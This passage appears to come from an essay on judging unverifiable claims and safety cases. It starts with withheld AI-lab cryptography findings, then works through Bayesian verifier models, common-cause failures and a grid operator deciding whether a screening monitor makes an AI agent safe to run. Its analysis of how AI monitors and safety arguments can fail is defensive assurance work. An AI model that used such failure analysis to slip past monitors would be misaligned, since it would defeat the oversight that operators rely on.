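On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders had no argument to read. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

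Several government agencies had already confirmed that the companies' discoveries were real. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called them a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid.

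Whitehouse's statement is a real second opinion if the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, but it adds little if they accepted an American assessment. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. The word "valid" suggests some checking, but outsiders can't tell how much.

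If two teams found the same weakness independently, that would also be good evidence, since they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't say they found the same weakness, and outsiders have only the companies' word that they worked independently.

The companies' actions are more convincing. Both gain from a reputation for powerful models, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But they also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. That move is expensive, and other people can eventually check whether it happened.

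The NSA's record is a reason for caution. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened a suspicion that it had planted a weakness in a standard for generating random numbers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that much of the cryptography community regards the agency as a malicious actor. In this case, though, the belief that a weakness exists does not depend on the NSA alone.

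Official statements that seemed contradictory could both be right. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told some operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. The urgent advice was for the most sensitive government networks, whose secrets may have to be kept from foreign intelligence agencies for decades. Whitehouse was mainly reassuring people about their bank accounts. Watson's point about suspending judgment applies only when experts disagree about the same question, and these statements addressed different concerns.

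Outsiders also tried to work out which algorithms were weak. Soghoian describes two clues that point to elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption and digital signatures. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more broadly than other people do. The clues seem independent, but Schneier's anonymous source may have drawn on the same guidance.

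An outsider can infer very little from the silence of other experts. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so they could not object publicly even if they thought the official account was wrong. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at any future findings.

An outsider could reasonably believe that some cryptography now in use has a real weakness, and suspect that it concerns elliptic curves. The assurance of no immediate threat deserves less confidence. The people who gave it know far more than the public, but they also want to prevent a panic and might have said much the same if the danger had been greater. The electricity operator could not have told from any of this whether the weakness affected its own equipment.

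Anthropic and OpenAI could make their claim easier to check later, without revealing anything now, by publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of their withheld papers. Before the lattice papers came out, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could prove later that he had known it. According to Aaronson, whom Tsai quotes, somebody recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones, but adding a long random string to the text before hashing it would have prevented that. Once the withheld papers appear, outsiders could use the hash to confirm that the companies had not changed them and could judge the original claim against them, although the hash would be no evidence that the results are correct.

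## How much confidence a report supports and when to repeat the work

Once the operator has formed an opinion of a verifier, it can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a report from that verifier should change its mind. It needs three numbers: *p*, the probability it gave the claim before the report; *t*, the share of true claims that the verifier passes; and *f*, the share of false claims that the verifier passes. After a pass, the probability that the claim is true is

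*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by *t*/*f*, so this ratio measures the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, a pass raised the operator's confidence from 50% to 95%, so the verifier's ratio is about 20.

High confidence after a pass may come mostly from confidence held before the verifier's check. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a model of software testing with made-up figures. Under its assumptions, the software has about a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33.07% of the time. A pass therefore raises the probability only to 99.49%. Someone who started at 50% and accepted the same pass rates would reach about 75%.

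The weak point in this model is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. When Bloomfield and Rushby added a check that the specification was easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, the share of incorrect software that passed fell to 13.33%. An operator should therefore ask how often a verifier passes false claims. One of the few ways to find out is to plant known errors, as SoundnessBench does for neural network verifiers.

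### Four doubts about the screening program

The operator wants to know whether the vendor's screening program will block every command that could do serious harm. Suppose only four things could make the claim that it will false, and the operator's engineers have given each a probability. All the figures are invented.

| Doubt | Probability | Minimum confidence if a check removed this doubt |
|---|---|---|
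| The proof is wrong | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| The specification is wrong | 0.03 | 0.929 |
| The installed system differs from the verified one | 0.02 | 0.919 |
| The proof's assumptions are false on this grid | 0.05 | 0.949 |

The chance that at least one of several things has gone wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here those chances add up to 0.101, so the operator's confidence should be at least 0.899, however the problems are related. If the problems were independent, the figure would be 0.902.

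Confirming that the installed program is the verified one might take an afternoon and could raise confidence by 0.02, while re-deriving the proof would raise it by only 0.001, even if it took a team of specialists a year.

The calculation also depends on the list being complete. If the engineers set aside another 0.02 for problems nobody has thought of, the minimum falls to 0.879.

### When confidence is high enough to act

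Suppose the operator would gain $2 million from running the agent if the claim is true and lose $50 million if it is false. If the claim has probability *p*, the average result in millions is 2*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 50/52, or about 0.96. At a confidence of 0.899, running the agent would lose the operator about $3.25 million on average. The operator would therefore be wrong to switch the agent on, even though it can reasonably believe, at odds of nearly nine to one, that the screening program works.

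As the table shows, no single check would raise the operator's confidence above 0.96. The operator could reach 0.967 by reducing its doubt about the assumptions to 0.01, about the installed system to 0.002 and about the specification to 0.02.

The operator could also use the agent in a less risky way. If an engineer approves every command, the gain might be only $1 million and the loss only $5 million. Acting then requires a confidence of 5/6, or about 0.83, which the operator already has.

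The calculation assumes that a false claim always leads to the full loss. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that allows for different levels of risk:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is correct, and *R*₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is one in 10,000 if the argument is correct and one in 50 if it is wrong. With *P* at 0.899, the overall chance is about one in 470, and about 96% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the vendor improved the system until *R*₁ was zero, the overall chance would fall by only about 4%.

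Average gains and losses also don't show who gains and who loses. The operator keeps the $2 million, but a blackout would mostly hurt other people. A regulator might reasonably limit the chance of a serious accident regardless of the operator's savings.

### Whether the stakes change what one may believe

Philosophers disagree about whether the possible $50 million loss affects what the operator may believe or only what it may do. On the traditional view, only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), argues that the stakes affect what a person knows. In his example, Hannah sees long queues at her bank on a Friday and remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. Stanley says this memory is enough for her to know that she can come back tomorrow if little is at stake, but not if a bill is due and her account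 is nearly empty.

This view has odd consequences. Two engineers could have the same evidence about the screening program, and only one would know that it worked, because the other's employer had more to lose. An operator might also gain this knowledge by buying insurance, since it would then have less to lose.

An older dispute is closer to verifiers' position. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide when the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. He argued that no single threshold works, because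 one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with very different stakes.

Both sides can agree that the operator shouldn't deploy the agent at 0.899, so the operator can safely ignore the dispute if it has a probability. Often it has only a verdict, and an auditor who reports a pass has already decided how much evidence is enough, perhaps with a much less dangerous product in mind. Jeffrey's advice is better for relying parties because they can apply their own threshold to a probability but can't work out the probability from a pass. If a verifier can't give a probability, the operator should at least ask what would have led the verifier to report a failure.

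### Why a second verifier adds less than independence suggests

Suppose the operator hires a second verifier, and each verifier passes 5% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% of false claims would get past both.

Now suppose that 1% of false claims contain a flaw that neither verifier can detect, perhaps because both use the same software library. Each still passes 5% overall, so each passes about 4.04% of the other false claims, and these mistakes are independent. The share that both pass is

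0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116.

The chance that both verifiers pass a false claim is then 1.16%, nearly five times the figure for independent verifiers. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-cause failure. Hiring more verifiers barely helps. Five independent verifiers would all pass about one false claim in 3.2 million, but five with the same blind spot would still all pass about one in 100.

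Verifiers can make the same mistakes without sharing anything, because some claims are hard for everyone. Suppose nine in ten false claims are so obviously false that no verifier passes them, and each verifier passes half of the rest. Each verifier then passes 5% of false claims overall. Two verifiers who judge the hard claims independently would both pass 2.5% of false claims, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all false claims. An adversary can do even more damage. The Collatz "disproof", for example, got past two Lean checkers with unrelated bugs.

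Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities were told not to discuss the work, and each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

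Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this give wrong answers in close cases. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared mistakes. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

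Some supporters of multiple versions attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper says that the result may not extend to other programs and does not mean that multiple versions are useless.

AI agents also make shared mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models and three programming languages to generate the candidates. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three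 points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst group still failed 419 times because its programs contained the same mistake.

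A second verifier therefore protects well against one incompetent or careless verifier, but much less well against mistakes on a problem that is hard for everyone. To catch mistakes that both verifiers share, the operator would do better to look for what both took as given, such as the list of switching rules.

### Two lines of evidence for one claim

A safety case can also support a claim with two different kinds of evidence, such as a proof and a set of tests. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models such a case. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The evidence is a proof that the software meets its specification and 4,602 tests without a failure.

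The proof is misleading if the specification is wrong, and the tests are misleading if the oracle is wrong. These two errors are linked, because people usually derive the oracle from the specification. In one example, the specification and the oracle each had an 80% chance of being correct. The chance that both were wrong was 10%, rather than the 4% it would be if the errors were independent.

The doubt about the claim was 0.12 with the proof alone and 0.074 with the tests alone. Multiplying these gives 0.009, but the model gave 0.062 for both together, so the proof added very little to the tests. In a more favourable example, with different beliefs about the specification and the oracle, the doubt was 0.12 with either line of evidence alone and 0.045 with both. That is a worthwhile improvement, though still about three times the product.

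Littlewood and Wright also found a case where adding a successful proof made the claim less likely. Confidence was 0.9996 after 10,006 clean tests alone, but fell to 0.967 when the proof was added. In their model, any program will pass verification against a wrong specification, whereas a flawed program hardly ever passes against a correct one. A successful proof therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification was wrong, the oracle probably was too, so the clean tests counted for less.

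Some of the figures in that example look unrealistic, and Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts would hold such beliefs. But the reasoning is sensible. If the vendor's proof succeeded at the first attempt, that might be because the program is excellent or because the switching rules require very little.

The operator can make the two lines of evidence more independent by having its own staff write the expected test results from accident records, without seeing the vendor's rules. Then a rule missing from the specification won't automatically be missing from the tests.

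### The probability that a program is perfect

A proof aims to show that a program never fails, while a safety case often requires an estimate of how often a whole system will fail. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two using Bev Littlewood's idea of the probability that a program is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is.

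Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea to a system with two parts, either of which can keep it safe. Part A is reliable but too complicated to be perfect. Part B is simple enough that it might be. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fails on a proportion *a* of demands.
2. B has a probability *b* of not being perfect.
3. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is not perfect.
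4. Therefore the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most *a* × *b*.

Multiplying A's failure rate, *a*, by the probability that B isn't perfect, *b*, is valid because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. If B isn't perfect, the bound allows for the worst case, that B fails whenever A does. Multiplying the two parts' failure rates would be wrong, because both parts might fail on the same hard demands.

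For the electricity operator, A could be the AI agent and B the screening program. Suppose the agent sends a dangerous command on one in 1,000 occasions. The four doubts about the screening program add up to 0.101, so the chance that a dangerous command gets through on any one occasion is at most 0.001 × 0.101, or about one in 10,000. The operator couldn't get such a figure from the proof alone or from a record of the agent's behaviour alone. Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to systems, of a kind proposed for aircraft, in which a monitor can also do harm by intervening when it shouldn't.

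An average of one in 10,000 can be misleading. Over 10,000 occasions, the agent would send about ten dangerous commands. There is about a 90% chance that the screening program would block them all and a 10% chance that it might let several through.

The operator also has to estimate *a* and *b*, and *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* warns that an assessor's beliefs about them will not be independent. Suppose the vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful vendor's agent has *a* = 0.0002 and *b* = 0.02, and a careless one's has *a* = 0.0018 and *b* = 0.18. The average *a* is 0.001 and the average *b* is 0.1, which multiply to 0.0001. But the average of the two products is 0.000164, about two-thirds higher, because a careless vendor is likely to have built both parts badly.

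### When repeating the work pays

A check is worth doing only if its result could change a decision. Re-deriving the proof is therefore not worthwhile for the operator at present, because even if the new proof succeeded, the operator's confidence would be 0.900 and it would still decline to run the agent. Checking the assumptions alone is not worthwhile either, because a successful check would bring confidence only to 0.949, which is also too low.

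Suppose instead that the operator pays for checks of the specification, the installed program and the assumptions, and that these checks find any fault there is. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that no two of the four things have gone wrong together. There is then a 90% chance that the checks find nothing and the operator runs the agent. Its average gain, counting the cases where it declines as zero, is

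0.899 × $2 million − 0.001 × $50 million ≈ $1.75 million.

The operator should pay up to that amount for the three checks together. Having the proof re-derived as well would be worth another $50,000, because it would remove the remaining 0.001 chance of losing $50 million. That probably wouldn't cover a second proof on the scale of Cedar's, but replaying the existing proof is clearly worthwhile because it takes a computer only a few minutes.

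The balance can be very different for a published theorem that no program has checked. Suppose the operator would otherwise rely on such a theorem, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a mistake that would cost the operator $50 million. A perfect re-derivation is then worth up to $2.5 million, and one by a team that catches only half of such mistakes is worth up to $1.25 million. The team should work from the statement of the theorem and read the published proof only afterwards, to avoid repeating its mistakes.

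Repeating the work can also be worth the cost to a group when it isn't worth it to any one member. If 100 operators used the same screening program and had the same amount at stake, a re-derivation worth $50,000 to each would be worth $5 million to the group. Each operator has a reason to wait for another to pay, so a regulator or an industry body may have to commission the work.

### What random spot checks show

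The operator can repeat part of the work when repeating all of it would cost too much. Suppose it picks 59 of the vendor's test records at random, repeats the tests and finds no errors. If 5% of the records were wrong, the chance of 59 clean checks would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so this result supports an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1%, the operator needs 299 clean checks. In general, *n* clean checks support an error rate below about 3/*n*.

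The calculation holds only if the checker recognises every error and the records are chosen at random, outside the vendor's control. If the checker misses half the errors, 59 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10%, and the operator needs 119 clean checks to support a rate below 5%.

The operator should decide how many checks to make before it starts. If it finds one error in 59 checks and carries on until the figures look better, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. A plan that allows for one error needs 93 checks from the start.

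The operator can't infer much about any particular record from a low error rate. If 20 of the vendor's 1,000 records are wrong, an operator who checks 59 at random has about a 30% chance of finding no errors, and the 20 wrong records might all concern the most dangerous kind of fault. The operator should check every record that its decision depends on heavily and sample the rest.

Spot checks also can't support claims of extremely low failure rates. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in a million demands, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that combining separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because nobody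 can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. A claim that strong needs other support, such as a proof, and doubts about the proof then limit how much confidence the claim deserves.

### The dispute over putting numbers on safety cases

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like these. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single number.

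The results can also be implausible. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. In one of their examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%. Graydon and Holloway also found that people who propose such methods usually illustrate them with examples and don't test whether they work.

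Barrett and colleagues found a different problem when they applied Assurance 2.0, the method DeepMind's reviewers used, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence for the part as a whole to reach 95%. A full safety case has many more components. The researchers doubt that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future.

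In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, stopped recommending the two calculations behind that result for general use. One multiplies the confidences in the separate claims, and the other adds up the doubts. Both give low figures for any large argument, whatever its structure. The new method depends on how the claims support the conclusion, which makes an enormous difference. These are their results for three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

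| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relation is unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each covers an equal and separate part of the risk | Take the average | 0.85 |
| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

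A vendor could therefore get almost any answer by describing the argument differently, so a reviewer has to check the description before the arithmetic. Adding the doubts about the operator's four conditions is right because all four must hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 consider numbers last. They first check the logic and deal with the defeaters, so they would already have rejected an argument with a hopeless list of hazards. This answers the example, but it doesn't show that the method's figures match how often systems turn out to be safe, which nobody seems to have tested.

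In favour of expressing confidence in numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. But they also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI developers should publish numerical risk estimates, even if they are guesses, so that other people can criticise them. They examined frameworks that five developers had published between late 2023 and early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They expect honest estimates to show that the risk is unacceptable. The argument for publishing estimates doesn't depend on that prediction, because a claim that the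 risk is "low" is hard to disprove.

Barrett and colleagues propose getting the estimates from a version of the Delphi method that uses language models as the experts. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts make separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Anyone could rerun the procedure with language models and read the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel.

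A reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate. The language models on a panel may share training data and blind spots, so their agreement could be another common-cause failure, like the wrong circles in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A vendor could also try several models and publish the most favourable panel. Before relying on such a panel, the operator should check its past estimates against what happened. Until then, the panel is more useful for finding reasons for doubt than for estimating how serious they are.

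The operator doesn't always need accurate figures. It declined to run the agent because its doubts added up to 0.101 and it could accept no more than about 0.038. Even if the engineers had overestimated every doubt by a factor of two, the correct total would be about 0.05, which is still too high. If the total had been 0.035, the decision would have depended on differences too small for anyone to estimate, and the operator would have done better to start with an engineer approving every command.
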